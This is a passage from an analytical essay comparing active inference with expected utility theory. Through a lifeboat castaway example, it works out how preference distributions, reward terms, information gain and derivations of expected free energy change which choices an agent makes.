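Junker and colleagues make a similar point with the example of an agent that can't read the menu at the only restaurant in an Italian village. The agent orders at random and keeps a tally of its orders. By chance it orders spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, which makes it more likely to order spaghetti again, until it concludes that it is the sort of creature that enjoys spaghetti. The taste of the food plays no part in this process. People, however, can often tell after one bite whether they like a dish, and some dislikes, such as the aversion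 to pain, need no learning.

They argue that this creates a dilemma. If an agent updates its preferences and beliefs on the same evidence by the same rule, the two will converge, and the agent can no longer want one thing while expecting another. If it updates its preferences by a different rule, the theory must explain how the agent learns what is good for it, and counting outcomes won't explain that. Junker and colleagues think active inference could borrow an explanation from reinforcement learning, in which rewards teach an agent what to do. The only obstacle they see is the ambition to explain the whole mind by one kind of inference.

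### The premise that goes

If C is fixed, or the agent learns it by a separate rule, active inference drops the third premise of the lifeboat argument, that wanting an outcome is expecting it. The castaway can want to eat, and plan for it, while giving eating a low probability. A single state still can't assign two probabilities to the same meal, but the 0.10 and the 0.99 now belong to different states, and only the 0.10 is a forecast.

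So the objection fails against this version of the theory, though it still holds against the version that relies on optimistic predictions. Proponents can't use this version to answer the objection and then claim the simplicity of the other. An agent with Q and C has a belief and a desire, both written as probabilities, and Hume could have accepted that. The theory then differs from expected utility only in representing the desire as numbers that must add up to 1 and in the value it assigns to information.

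## Reward written as log-probability, and reward added as a separate term

The preference distribution C and the utilities of 1 and 0 describe the same wish for a meal, and a short formula turns utilities into preferences:

$$C(o) = \frac{e^{\beta u(o)}}{Z}$$

Here $u(o)$ is the utility of an outcome, β is a positive number that sets the strength of the preference, and $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $\ln C(o) = \beta u(o) - \ln Z$, so the log-preference is the utility multiplied by β and shifted by a constant.

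If C(eat) is 0.99, eating is 99 times as probable as hunger, so β is ln 99, or about 4.6 nats. Signalling therefore scores 0.37 nats higher under C, which is 4.6 times the 0.08 difference in expected utility between the two acts. Doubling β raises C(eat) to 0.9999 and doubles the 0.37-nat difference, but doesn't change how the acts rank.

Writers inside and outside active inference use this translation. Sajid and colleagues obtain the prior probability of an outcome by applying the softmax function to its utility. The 2024 overview *Reinforcement Learning* gives the same formula, and *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) says that preferences can be "understood as exponentiated rewards". But a probability distribution has properties that a utility function lacks, and three of them cause problems.

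### Twice the utility, half the curiosity

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, u and 2u express the same preferences, but in active inference they produce different agents, because expected free energy also counts information gain, which doesn't change when the utilities double. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) makes the trade-off explicit. Dividing the score by β, where β multiplies utility, leaves expected utility plus information gain divided by β. One nat of information is therefore worth 0.22 of a meal when β is 4.6 and 0.11 when β is 9.2.

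Suppose the castaway also has a fishing line but no time to both fish and signal. Fishing brings a meal with probability 0.15 and, since a bite is pure luck, tells the castaway nothing about any hidden state. (Leave aside the small chance that a ship finds the boat meanwhile.)

| Act | Chance of a meal | Information gain | Score with β = 4.6 | Score with β = 9.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 1.18 |
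| Fish | 0.15 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.38 |

The score here is information gain plus β times expected utility, and higher is better. An expected utility maximiser fishes on either scale. The active inference agent signals on the first scale and fishes on the second, switching when C(eat) passes about 0.995. Raising the precision γ in the softmax rule would not change which act it favours, because γ multiplies the food and information terms equally.

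A defender can answer that β is measurable, by offering the castaway a smaller chance of food together with some useless information and seeing how much food they give up. That is fair, but it treats information as one more thing the castaway values, with β setting how much food they would trade for it. A theorist who writes down 0.99 merely because it looks like a strong preference has then set that trade-off unintentionally. Wei warns that an agent with too low a β may become "distracted" by information, and *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference (2020)* shows that minimising expected free energy maximises expected reward in the limit as β goes to infinity.

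### Preferences that cannot add up to one

Suppose the castaway wants to be rescued but doesn't mind on which day, and there is no last possible day. Every day has the same utility, so C must give every day the same probability. These probabilities sum to zero if each is zero, and to infinity otherwise. They can't sum to 1, so no such C exists, even though the castaway's attitude is coherent. The same problem arises whenever there are infinitely many separate outcomes whose utilities never fall below some fixed level.

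If the castaway dislikes delay, whether C exists can depend on β. Let the utility of rescue on day $n$ be −0.2 ln $n$. With β at 4.6, the weight on day $n$ is $1/n^{0.92}$, and these weights add up to infinity, so C does not exist. With β at 9.2, the weight is $1/n^{1.84}$, the total is finite, and C exists. This happens even though the two values of β give utility functions that express exactly the same preferences.

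The usual remedy is a base measure, a starting weight $p_0(o)$ for each outcome:

$$C(o) = \frac{p_0(o)\,e^{\beta u(o)}}{Z}$$

*Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) uses this form for an economic agent choosing among acts, with a prior over acts tilted towards the more valuable ones. For the patient castaway, the base $p_0$ could halve with each day, from 1/2 for the first to 1/4 for the second and so on, so that C adds up to 1. But the log-preference for rescue on day ten is then 6.2 nats lower than for day one, although the castaway doesn't care which day rescue comes. An agent that scores plans by ln C would therefore hurry unless it first subtracted ln $p_0$.

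A low value of C can therefore mean that the agent dislikes an outcome or that the base gives it little weight. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) makes the related criticism that active inference merges utilities and priors into a single fixed "desired prior", so an agent can't optimise them separately. If the base is what usually happens, C also favours typical outcomes over unusual ones. The same problem arose in the example of insects, many of whose offspring die.

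### Ninety-nine dishes

Dividing an outcome into kinds can also change a preference. Suppose the ship's cook serves either fish or bread, and the castaway likes them equally. If eating as a whole keeps its probability of 0.99, each dish gets 0.495, and the gap between a dish and hunger falls from ln 99 to ln 49.5, or from 4.6 nats to 3.9. This split alone lowers the preference for signalling, leaving information aside, from 0.37 to 0.31. With ninety-nine dishes, each has a probability of 0.01, the same as hunger, so C no longer encodes a preference for any meal over going without.

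Translating from utilities avoids this. Fish and bread both have a utility of 1, so both keep the gap of ln 99, and the total probability of eating rises to 0.995. The conflict comes from treating C as basic. The probability of a meal is the sum of the probabilities of the dishes, but its utility is not the sum of their utilities. When the menu grows, a theorist has to hold either the probability of eating or the gap fixed, and only fixing the gap keeps the castaway equally hungry.

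The full score sometimes hides the problem. If ninety-nine different ships might be near, each serving its own dish, signalling has the same expected free energy as before. But C now gives each dish the same probability as hunger, so the castaway's only reason to signal is to learn which ship is there. A base measure that gives each dish a ninety-ninth of the weight of a meal would fix this, provided the theorist again removes it before scoring plans.

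### Bayesian decision theory in disguise?

Gershman asks why utility should have anything to do with probability, since someone born into poverty will very probably lack basic goods. The link depends on the assumption that evolution gave us favourable expectations. But Gershman argues that if a theorist may choose the probabilities to fit the utilities, active inference is potentially "just Bayesian decision theory in disguise".

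Writing reward as a log-probability works only if the log-probability stands for preference. Gershman first examines a score that takes the log-probability from the agent's own forecast under each policy. This score equals the entropy of the outcomes minus the information gain. It is 0.063 for signalling and 0.055 for drifting, and the castaway chooses the lower score, so he drifts. Replacing the forecast with the preference distribution C makes him signal.

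Gershman allows for real differences between the two theories if probabilities and utilities don't coincide, or if they do but the brain uses different approximations or neural machinery to compute with them. He doesn't count the value of information as a distinctive prediction, because an ordinary expected-utility agent also gives up reward for information it can use later. In a footnote, he adds that one can always write utilities as log-probabilities, and that whether people's beliefs and preferences coincide is an empirical question. One can always do this for a finite set of outcomes, but an infinite set may need a base measure.

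The lifeboat example is awkward for proponents of writing reward as log-probability. If C is a belief about what will happen, the theory differs from expected utility theory but is wrong, since the castaway's bets would show that they don't expect rescue. If C can be anything that fits the castaway's choices, the theory can get the choice right, but so can expected utility theory.

Sajid and colleagues accept that a reward function can be read as a log-preference "or vice versa", but insist that matching a distribution differs from maximising reward. A result from Torresan and colleagues shows they are right. In their grid, agents that preferred only the far corner at every step sometimes scored failing policies above successful ones. A successful policy takes four moves, and the agent confidently predicts that the first three will land in squares it does not prefer. Its prediction for a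 policy it has rarely tried is more spread out, which puts it closer to the sharply peaked preference distribution C than a confident prediction of the wrong square.

In a simplified version, suppose C gives the corner a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest equally among the other eight squares. The successful policy has a total risk of 20.1 nats, while a policy that leaves the agent with no idea where it will be at any of the four steps has a risk of only 15.0. If the agent counted only average surprise under C, the part that corresponds to expected utility, the successful policy would score better, at 20.1 against 23.8. Torresan and colleagues see a benefit in favouring unfamiliar policies, because trying them teaches the agent where they lead. But an agent that wants the corner should take the known route, at least when it has only one attempt.

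### A common unit is not a price

Proponents' more direct reply to Gershman is that expected utility theory has no unit of its own, while active inference measures both preference and information in nats, so an agent can add them. Wei reports that many see this "same currency" as one of active inference's main attractions.

But a shared unit doesn't determine how much one term counts against the other. The fishing example used nats throughout, but the castaway's choice still depended on β. A proponent could set β from what happens to the creature. An animal that eats on 99 days out of 100 would have a C(eat) of 0.99 and a β of 4.6. This would make the theory testable, but it implies, as learning C by counting meals does, that a creature used to hunger cares less about food.

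Engineers who use active inference tend to state explicitly how much weight they give information gain relative to reward. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) multiplies information gain by an adjustable coefficient, which falls as the agent becomes certain enough. It also estimates the "local exchange rate between information and regret", where regret is what the agent loses by not taking the best act. In *Curiosity is Knowledge*, Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026) prove that sufficient curiosity lets an agent learn the truth and keep its total regret bounded. They warn that too little curiosity leaves the agent stuck with what it knows, and that too much wastes effort on exploration.

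*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) constructs a case of the second kind. In each early episode, an informative act offers at least 0.09 nats of information, and β times the reward advantage of the better act is less than that. An agent that always picks the highest-scoring act therefore takes the informative one every time, for a number of episodes that grows with the size of the model, while an agent that samples from the softmax probabilities takes it more than half the time.

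### The case for a separate utility

Some critics would add utility as a separate quantity instead of expressing it as log-probability. In *The utilitarian brain*, Hemmatian, Varshney and colleagues (2023) argue that no theory can unify the brain sciences unless it explains decisions, and that reducing prediction error and uncertainty doesn't explain them.

In their cases, as in the lifeboat, the value of an improbable outcome guides the choice. A routine cancer test will probably find nothing, yet doctors want a test that rarely misses a cancer, even if it raises many false alarms, because a miss can kill and a false alarm leads only to another test. Researchers do the reverse, commonly limiting false positives to 5% while accepting misses up to 20%. A student may expect to fail an exam and still study for it.

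Hemmatian and colleagues reject the appeal to evolved expectations because defining expectation loosely enough to cover having good grades would make the theory almost untestable.

They also cite people who die for a political cause whose chance of success is close to zero or exactly zero. The value of success cannot explain the zero case. If the castaway were certain that no ship was near, signalling and drifting would have the same expected utility, however much a meal was worth. A utility theorist must then say that people value the fight itself, as Hemmatian and colleagues do when they mention the value of merely imagining the ideal.

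They give two examples against replacing utility with curiosity. People push unpleasant memories out of mind, which increases uncertainty, and most people who see a large shape in the dark that may be a deer or a leopard would keep their distance rather than find out. They attribute to Gershman the view that reward is information gain, but Gershman presents information gain as only one possible utility and allows outcomes to be good or bad in other ways.

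Their restaurant example shows where the criticism applies. A familiar restaurant is decent, and a new one is equally likely to be terrible or great. Reducing uncertainty favours the new one, while avoiding error favours the old one, and they see no way to decide between these aims without a notion of good food. A preference distribution C makes the choice possible, but only because it already ranks the meals. Suppose C assigns probability 0.1 to a terrible meal, 0.3 to a decent one and 0.6 to a great one. The familiar restaurant then scores 1.20 nats, where lower is better. The new one scores 1.41 before information and 0.71 after subtracting the 0.69 nats the diner would learn, so the diner tries it.

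Hemmatian and colleagues accept this. They exempt models with an independent preference distribution from their criticism, since such models don't reduce preference to anything else. So their argument counts against treating wanting as expecting, but not against the version with Q and C.

### Their formula, term by term

To measure how much each consideration contributes, they propose to score an act $a$ in a context $s$ as follows, with $y$ for its outcomes:

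$$V(a \mid s) = w_1(s)\Big[\sum_y U(y \mid s,a)\,p(y \mid s,a) - U(s)\Big] - w_2(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p(y \mid s,a)\,\|\,p(y \mid s)\big]$$

| Term | Meaning | In the lifeboat |
|---|---|---|
| The sum over $y$ | Expected utility of the act | 0.10 for signalling, 0.02 for drifting |
| $U(s)$ | Utility of leaving things as they are | 0, for staying hungry |
| The KL divergence | How far the act moves the probabilities of the outcomes from where they stood | 0.084 for signalling and 0 for drifting, if the castaway was going to drift |
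| $w_1(s)$ and $w_2(s)$ | The weight of each consideration in this context | To be estimated from behaviour |

If both weights are 0.5, signalling scores 0.008 and drifting 0.010, so the castaway drifts. The formula measures divergence from the castaway's present prospects, whereas active inference measures risk as divergence from preferred outcomes. The formula therefore penalises an act that greatly improves the chance of a meal, because the act changes that chance. Raising the utility of a meal from 1 to 10 would make the castaway signal, so this formula also has a problem of scale, which the weights have to correct for.

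Hemmatian and colleagues expect the weights on utility and information to differ between tasks, with utility mattering more in choosing a restaurant and information more in a game of Twenty Questions. They also discuss an experiment in which people crossed a grid with hidden traps and changed their route once they knew that others would learn from watching them. The best explanation was that they were trying to reduce the watchers' uncertainty about the rewards, a goal that combines utility and information.

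Hemmatian and colleagues want researchers to estimate the weights separately in each study and compare them later, but they leave the details of estimation to future work. This approach could show where each consideration matters, but weights that change with every context can fit almost any choice. A stricter test would estimate them in one task and use them to predict behaviour in another. Proponents seem to have published no direct reply, and a university's publication record for *The utilitarian brain* lists a single citation.

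### Learning C from rewards and experts

Many builders of active inference agents have brought reward back. Torresan and colleagues say that specifying C "effectively corresponds" to designing a reward function. Their hard goals resemble a reward given only at the finish, and their goals for each step resemble the intermediate rewards used to guide a learner. Large applications often treat the reward signal as one more observation and set C to favour high values of it. *AXIOM* (2025), a system that learns to play games in minutes, learns a model of reward, and its planner uses the log-probability of reward as the utility term alongside information gain.

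Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, show that expected free energy can serve as the negative of a value function, which a reinforcement learner uses to predict its future reward. The log-preference then becomes part of the reward at each step. They say that choosing preferences is the same problem as designing rewards, and they learn the preferences from an expert's behaviour. In their experiments, the method was comparable to traditional ways of inferring a reward from expert behaviour.

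A learner that derives its preferences from how often experts achieve each outcome copies their luck rather than what they want. Suppose expert castaways always signal by firing the flare and, at the original odds, eat one time in ten. A learner that counted their outcomes would set C(eat) to 0.10. At those odds it would also signal, because signalling reproduces the experts' outcomes. With a ship in plain view, signalling brings a meal with probability 0.80 and drifting with probability 0.16. Drifting is closer to 0.10, so the learner drifts.

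Nguyen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Neurorobot Policy under Limited Demonstration Data through Preference Regret*, avoid this by learning preferences only from successes. Their simulated robots start with five episodes of expert demonstration and add their own successful attempts. A model learns what the next state on a successful path would look like. The robot then trains on this quantity:

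$$R = r^o - (r^p - r^o) + \alpha H$$

Here $r^o$ is the reward the robot predicts for the states it expects, $r^p$ is the reward it predicts for the states it prefers, and $H$ is the entropy of its predicted states, which is weighted by an α of about 0.0003. The term in brackets is the "preference regret", the reward the robot misses by falling short of the preferred path. Nguyen and colleagues report better results than other leading methods that combine demonstrations with reward.

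In a single choice like the castaway's, the regret term doesn't change how reward ranks the acts. If a meal is worth 1, $r^p$ is 1 for both acts. Without the entropy term, signalling scores 0.20 − 1 = −0.80 and drifting scores 0.04 − 1 = −0.96, and each score is twice the act's expected utility, minus 1. On a long task, the predicted path can also guide the robot at each step. But the robot has a model of reward from the start, and someone has to decide which attempts count as successes before the robot can learn from them.

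### What reward costs the theory

Doing without reward was attractive because a single quantity, free energy, would explain perception, action and desire. With a separate reward term, free energy no longer explains why the castaway wants food. Hemmatian and colleagues trace utility to pleasure and pain as evolution shaped them, but an advocate of expected utility could say the same. Sajid and colleagues criticised reward as circular, and that criticism then applies to active inference too, unless biology or other independent evidence identifies what the agent wants.

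Adding reward as a separate term gives the theorist a utility that doesn't have to be normalised like a probability or change when more outcomes are added. It also makes explicit how much reward the agent would give up for information. The version with Q and C had already stopped trying to derive what an agent wants from what it expects, so the extra term mainly makes that version less simple. It is a much greater loss for anyone who still holds that goals are only predictions.

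Reward can also replace C without changing the rest of the theory. The agent can still use variational free energy to work out whether a ship is near, and it can still add information gain to the value of a meal. Expected utility theory has no bonus for information itself. If the bonus follows from the same principle as perception, proponents have a reason to include it that doesn't depend on what the castaway values.

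## Whether expected free energy follows from minimising free energy

Proponents argue that the bonus does follow. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) reconstruct their usual argument in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*:

1. A system that persists minimises free energy.
2. This applies to all its internal states, including those that select its policies.
3. It must therefore expect to choose policies that will minimise free energy in the future. If it expected anything else, it would choose other policies and would not be minimising free energy.
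4. The future is uncertain, so the quantity it minimises is the expected free energy, G.

Whether the opening premise helps depends on how one reads the free energy principle. Junker and colleagues distinguish two readings. On the weaker one, anything that persists can be described as if it minimised free energy, which puts no limits on what happens inside the castaway's head. On the stronger one, living things contain mechanisms that minimise free energy, but supporting that claim requires evidence about brains, which the principle doesn't provide.

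Minimising a quantity is also different from expecting to minimise it. A marble rolling into a bowl lowers its energy without expecting anything. Friston's simulated car reached its parking place by reducing present errors and had no beliefs about its future free energy. So the third step applies only to systems that choose by forming beliefs about their own policies. That restriction is fair, since the castaway is a planner, but it means the step no longer follows from persistence alone. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025), a paper by proponents, says that planning emerges "by placing priors over paths to minimise expected free energy". On this wording, the theorist puts the expectation into the model.

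Most of the technical dispute is about the last step, because G is not the only candidate for the free energy of a future outcome.

### A cost that turns into a benefit

In perception, free energy has two parts:

$$F = \mathrm{KL}\big[Q(s \mid o)\,\|\,P(s)\big] - \sum_s Q(s \mid o)\,\ln P(o \mid s)$$

The first part, complexity, measures how far the belief has moved from the prior, and the second measures how badly the new belief accounts for the observation. When the castaway saw smoke and raised the probability of a ship from 0.125 to 0.5, the free energy was 1.743 nats, of which 0.413 was complexity. Moving away from the prior adds complexity, so it can lower free energy only if the new belief explains the observation better.

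Information gain is the same distance, averaged over the outcomes a policy might produce. The distance raises free energy in perception, but its average lowers G.

Millidge and colleagues ask what a faithful extension to the future would look like. They require it to compare the agent's belief after an observation with its model, as free energy does, and to be an upper bound on surprise. They call the result the free energy of the future (FEF). Let $\tilde P$ be a model with the agent's goals built in, and average over the outcomes and states predicted under the policy:

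$$\mathrm{FEF}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln Q(s \mid o) - \ln \tilde P(o,s)\big]$$

$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln Q(s \mid \pi) - \ln \tilde P(o,s)\big]$$

The formulas differ only in their first term. The FEF has the belief the agent will hold after seeing the outcome, while G has the belief it holds beforehand. Splitting up the model shows what this does to information gain (IG):

$$\mathrm{FEF}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \tilde P(o \mid s)\big] + \mathrm{IG}$$

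$$G(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \tilde P(o)\big] - \mathrm{IG}$$

Lower scores are better, so adding information gain to the score discourages exploration and subtracting it encourages exploration. Subtracting one original formula from the other shows that G equals the FEF minus the information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that curiosity is in G "by construction" and does not come from extending free energy into the future.

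The remaining terms also differ, so the signs alone don't settle the question. How much the FEF discourages exploration depends on how the theorist builds goals into the model. One model could give a meal a probability of 0.99 whether or not a ship is near. The model normally used to derive G combines the 0.99 with accurate beliefs about what getting or not getting a meal would reveal about the ship.

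| Score | Signal | Drift | Advantage of signalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEF, with a meal at 0.99 in every state | 4.41 | 4.56 | 0.15 |
| FEF, with the model used to derive G | 4.15 | 4.51 | 0.37 |
| G | 3.88 | 4.47 | 0.59 |

In the middle row, the FEF equals the average surprise under C, so it ranks acts exactly as expected utility does. Millidge and colleagues show in an appendix that this happens whenever the agent's inference is exact. So on the model that proponents of active inference use, the natural extension of free energy leads to expected utility theory.

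### A bound on the wrong side

In perception, free energy is never less than surprise, so lowering it puts a ceiling on surprise. G normally lies below the average surprise it is meant to control, by the amount of the information gain. For signalling it is 3.88 against 4.15. An agent can therefore lower G by widening the gap, without making a meal any more likely. (G can lie above the surprise when the agent's beliefs are poor approximations, but good inference removes that exception.)

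Millidge and colleagues also examine attempts to prove that G follows from minimising free energy. One requires hidden states and observations to be independent, in which case looking at the horizon would reveal nothing about ships. Another requires the agent's beliefs to be the same before and after the observation, which makes the information gain zero and so removes the term the proof was meant to justify.

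A defender of G can argue that the gap closes over time. As the agent learns, it has less left to find out, and what it has learned helps it get what it wants. Millidge and colleagues accept this as a practical argument for G, but people usually give the same argument for adding an exploration bonus by hand. Exploration helps the castaway only if the castaway can use the information in later choices.

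Millidge and colleagues propose a replacement, the free energy of the expected future, which measures how far the agent's predictions are from its desires. It rewards information, and it reduces to ordinary free energy once the observation is known, so one formula covers perception and planning. In the lifeboat example it equals risk without ambiguity, which is 3.82 for signalling and 4.42 for drifting. However, it starts by assuming that the agent has desires and should bring its predictions into line with them. They leave open which quantity the free energy principle requires, if any, and allow that the continuous-time version of the theory may contain a connection they haven't found.

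### Four formulas under one name

G still needs a definition, even if it does not have to be derived. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2024) identifies four formulas in use and tries to derive them all from one. It distinguishes the forecast, which contains the agent's predictions, from the target, which contains the agent's preferences. Risk then measures how far the forecast differs from the target, either over observations, such as eating, or over hidden states, such as a ship being near.

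| | Starting from risk over observations | Starting from risk over states |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over observations plus ambiguity | The definition | Not recovered |
| Average surprise under the preferences, minus information gain | Recovered | Not recovered |
| Risk over states plus ambiguity | Recovered as an upper bound | The definition |
| Average surprise of states and observations under the target, minus the entropy of predicted states | Recovered as an upper bound | Recovered |
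| Justification in the literature | None | Follows if the agent aims to reach its preferred states |

The definition that yields all four formulas has no justification, and the one with a justification yields only two.

The justified definition also gives the wrong answer in the lifeboat if the relevant hidden states are "ship" and "no ship". Neither act changes whether a ship is near, so the risk is the same for both. Only ambiguity differs, and it is lower for drifting (0.055) than for signalling (0.063), so the castaway drifts. A theorist who knows to make "rescued" a hidden state can fix this.

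Starting from risk over observations has its own price. To connect the formulas, Champion and colleagues need the forecast and the target to agree on how states produce observations. The preferred observations must then be ones that some distribution of states could produce. Suppose that in thick fog the castaway sees a light with probability 0.6 if a ship is near and 0.4 if not, and would like to see a light 80% of the time. Even if a ship were always near, the castaway would see a light only 60% of the time. Solving for the preferred probability of a ship, $c$, gives

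$$0.6\,c + 0.4\,(1-c) = 0.8, \qquad c = 2$$

The preferred probability of "no ship" would be −1. These numbers come from Champion and colleagues' example in the 2026 version of their paper. Only preferences between 0.4 and 0.6 are allowed in this fog.

This rule also excludes the preference of 0.99 for a meal. With a ship certainly near and the flare fired, the castaway eats with probability 0.8, so a preference of 0.99 would require the probability of a ship to be about 1.24. The castaway's preference is coherent, but the derivation treats C as a frequency that the world could produce, and a strong desire doesn't have to be one. Preferences over observations are unrestricted only if each state always produces its own observation, which is not true of ships seen through fog.

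The 2026 version concludes from this only that the various formulas are not interchangeable. Working active inference agents exist, and they can use preferences over states or over observations. The scores of 3.88 and 4.47 are still valid.

The paper also shows that if the two models must agree on what each observation reveals about the hidden state, then by Bayes' rule the agent's prior beliefs about states must equal its preferences about them. The castaway would have to believe in a ship exactly as strongly as he wanted one. Champion and colleagues find this assumption only in older presentations of the theory, such as a 2019 paper by Parr and Friston. They add that researchers now recognise variational and expected free energy as very different quantities, which is close to Schwarz's remark that perception and action minimise different things.

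### Deriving the score from physics

Some defenders start from physics instead. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024) assume that the agent and its surroundings change together as a random process, that the possible histories are countable, and that the agent is "precise". Precise here means that a detailed enough description of the agent's surroundings over time would determine all its sensations and acts. They defend this last assumption by noting that people are large enough for classical mechanics to apply to them. Da Costa's thesis, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, makes a similar argument in which classical mechanics governs the organism but not necessarily its environment.

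Let $h$ be the agent's history so far, $a$ a future course of action and $s$ the complete path of the surroundings. Da Costa and colleagues take the agent's predictions to be the probabilities of paths given $a$ and $h$, and its preferences to be their probabilities given $h$ alone. Expected free energy then equals the surprise of the act:

$$G(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln P(s \mid a,h) - \ln P(s,o \mid h)\big] = -\ln P(a \mid h)$$

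The proof is short. The path $s$ determines what the agent senses and does, so $P(s,o \mid h)$ equals $P(s \mid a,h)\,P(a \mid h)$. The first factor cancels, leaving $P(a \mid h)$, the probability of the act.

This holds however the agent behaves. A castaway who would fire the flare nine times out of ten has a G of 0.11 for firing it and 2.30 for drifting. For a castaway who would drift nine times out of ten, the figures are reversed, even if the ship, the flare and the hunger are the same. An act has a low G because the agent is likely to do it, so the castaway can't use the result to decide which act to choose.

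Da Costa and colleagues count this generality as a strength. Any reinforcement learner that meets their assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some set of preferences, so researchers can use the framework as a common language for comparing agents. That is useful, but an agent that maximises expected utility can fit the description as well as any other agent can.

The word "preferences" also changes meaning. The probability of a meal given the history is at most 0.10 whatever the castaway does, so it can't be the 0.99 that represents hunger. When Da Costa and colleagues simulate an agent in a maze, they set its preferences by hand to match rewards and losses of 1,000 dollars, instead of taking them from the derivation.

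Ambiguity also drops out, because the path of the surroundings determines what a precise agent will sense. Champion and colleagues discuss a related derivation, published by Friston and others in 2023, that requires random fluctuations to be almost absent. Friston and his co-authors accept that ambiguity is redundant under that condition, and say that applications keep it so that the agent seeks out unambiguous surroundings. In the lifeboat, though, a flare fails one time in five even when a ship is near. A complete description of the wind and the lookout's gaze might remove that uncertainty, but the castaway doesn't have one. Da Costa and colleagues say that they do not consider the agent's own representations.

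### Recovering the score by adding priors

Another group of researchers keeps ordinary variational free energy and changes the model. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* adds a preference distribution to the generative model, along with several "epistemic priors". Its main result is that the free energy of the enlarged model, apart from a constant, is

$$F[q] = \mathbb{E}_{q(\pi)}\big[G(\pi)\big] + \text{complexity}$$

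where $q$ is the agent's belief about everything in its future, including its own policy. Minimising free energy in the usual way then favours policies with a low G, although the agent also pays for moving its beliefs away from the original model.

The epistemic priors make it possible to derive expected free energy from minimising free energy, which earlier derivations could not do. One of these priors multiplies the weight of each state by $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the uncertainty about what the agent would observe in that state. The factor is 0.61 if a ship is near and the flare has gone up, because $H$ is then 0.50 nats, and it is 1 if there is no ship, because hunger is then certain. But a ship is not less likely to be near because its crew's response is hard to predict, so the factor expresses a dislike of ambiguity, even though it is written as a belief.

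These priors also depend on $q$, the belief that inference is supposed to produce, whereas a prior normally comes before inference. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) calls the result a "self-consistent optimization problem", in which priors and conclusions have to be found together. Nuijten and colleagues call the dependency circular and remove it by rewriting the priors as extra entropy terms, which shows what each addition does.

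| Added to the free energy of a model that contains the goal | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Ordinary inference, which can count on good luck |
| The planning correction | Maximises expected reward |
| The planning correction and a term for uncertainty about the next state | Minimises risk |
| All of these and two terms for uncertainty about observations | Minimises expected free energy |

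Expected utility maximisation and active inference are both on the list, and the principle of minimising free energy doesn't determine which one to use. Nuijten and colleagues say that only the choice of corrections makes active inference distinctive. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* reports experiments that point the same way, in which the epistemic priors were both necessary and sufficient for information-seeking.

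The list of priors also grows with the model. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* considers an agent that is also uncertain about the parameters governing how one state leads to the next, and adds another epistemic prior that rewards learning about them.

This work unifies perception, learning and planning in one procedure, and engineers can use standard inference software for all three. But the modeller supplies both the preference and the value placed on gaining information as inputs, and the procedure would run just as well without the latter.

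### Parsimony or scope

Junker and colleagues conclude that the theory is parsimonious if predictions are the only kind of mental state, but then it leaves much of motivation and action unexplained. To explain all of agency, they conclude, it would have to include states that work like desires.

The derivations do not remove this choice. The physics derivation uses only the probabilities of what will happen, but it fits both a castaway who drifts and one who signals. The variational derivation can favour signalling, but only after someone has added a preference for eating. A defender could reply that parsimony should mean having one procedure rather than one kind of mental state. That is a reasonable aim for a theory of the brain, but it is much more modest than the original promise to do without desire, and someone who believes in desires could accept it.

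Junker and colleagues also point out that researchers can use models with expected free energy (G) without accepting the broader claims of the free energy principle. A researcher who takes the wider scope can therefore keep G without deriving it, and judge it by the choices that result from minimising it.

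## Where the two theories choose differently

Under both theories, the castaway should fire the flare, so the lifeboat example as it stands can't show which theory leads to better decisions. The theories disagree when signalling would mean giving up a guaranteed meal, or when the castaway could study something interesting instead.

### Turning down a certain meal

Suppose the preference distribution C gives eating a probability of 0.6 and hunger 0.4. The castaway has one ration and can swap it for a sealed tin that holds food with probability 0.6. Opening the tin shows exactly what was in it, so neither choice involves any ambiguity, and expected free energy consists only of risk:

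$$\text{ration: } 1 \times \ln\frac{1}{0.6} = 0.51 \qquad \text{tin: } 0.6\,\ln\frac{0.6}{0.6} + 0.4\,\ln\frac{0.4}{0.4} = 0$$

In active inference, a lower score is better, so the castaway trades the ration for the tin. An expected utility maximiser keeps the ration as long as it prefers eating to hunger.

The active inference agent brings its predictions as close as possible to C, and a guaranteed meal overshoots the target of a 0.6 chance of food. The agent would even choose a tin with a 0.12 chance of food over the ration, because the tin's risk of 0.50 is still lower.

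Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, present this tendency as an advantage. In their account, closing the gap between likely and desired outcomes means pursuing the best state and also visiting several others. That makes sense for an animal that needs to eat, drink and sleep over a week, but less sense for a single meal, because a castaway who is only mildly hungry doesn't want to go without food 40% of the time.

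A defender can reply that 0.6 is the wrong number and that a hungry creature has a sharp preference. With C(eat) at 0.99, the ration has a risk of 0.01 and the tin 1.18, so the castaway keeps the ration. The castaway would still choose a tin over the ration if its chance of food were between about 0.973 and 1, but this mistake now loses less than 0.03 of a meal on average. The defender can't remove the mistake by setting C(eat) to 1. Hunger would then have a preferred probability of zero, so every act that might end in hunger would have infinite risk, and the castaway could no longer rank signalling above drifting.

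Sharpness helps less when several outcomes are equally good. Suppose fish and bread are each 99 times as probable under C as hunger. Certain fish has a risk of 0.70, while a tin that is equally likely to hold fish or bread has a risk of only 0.005. Expected utility theory ranks the two equally, so choosing the mixed tin does no harm. But the castaway would also give up certain fish for a mixed tin that is empty more than a fifth of the time. A stronger preference for food reduces the chance of hunger they would accept for variety, but they would still accept some.

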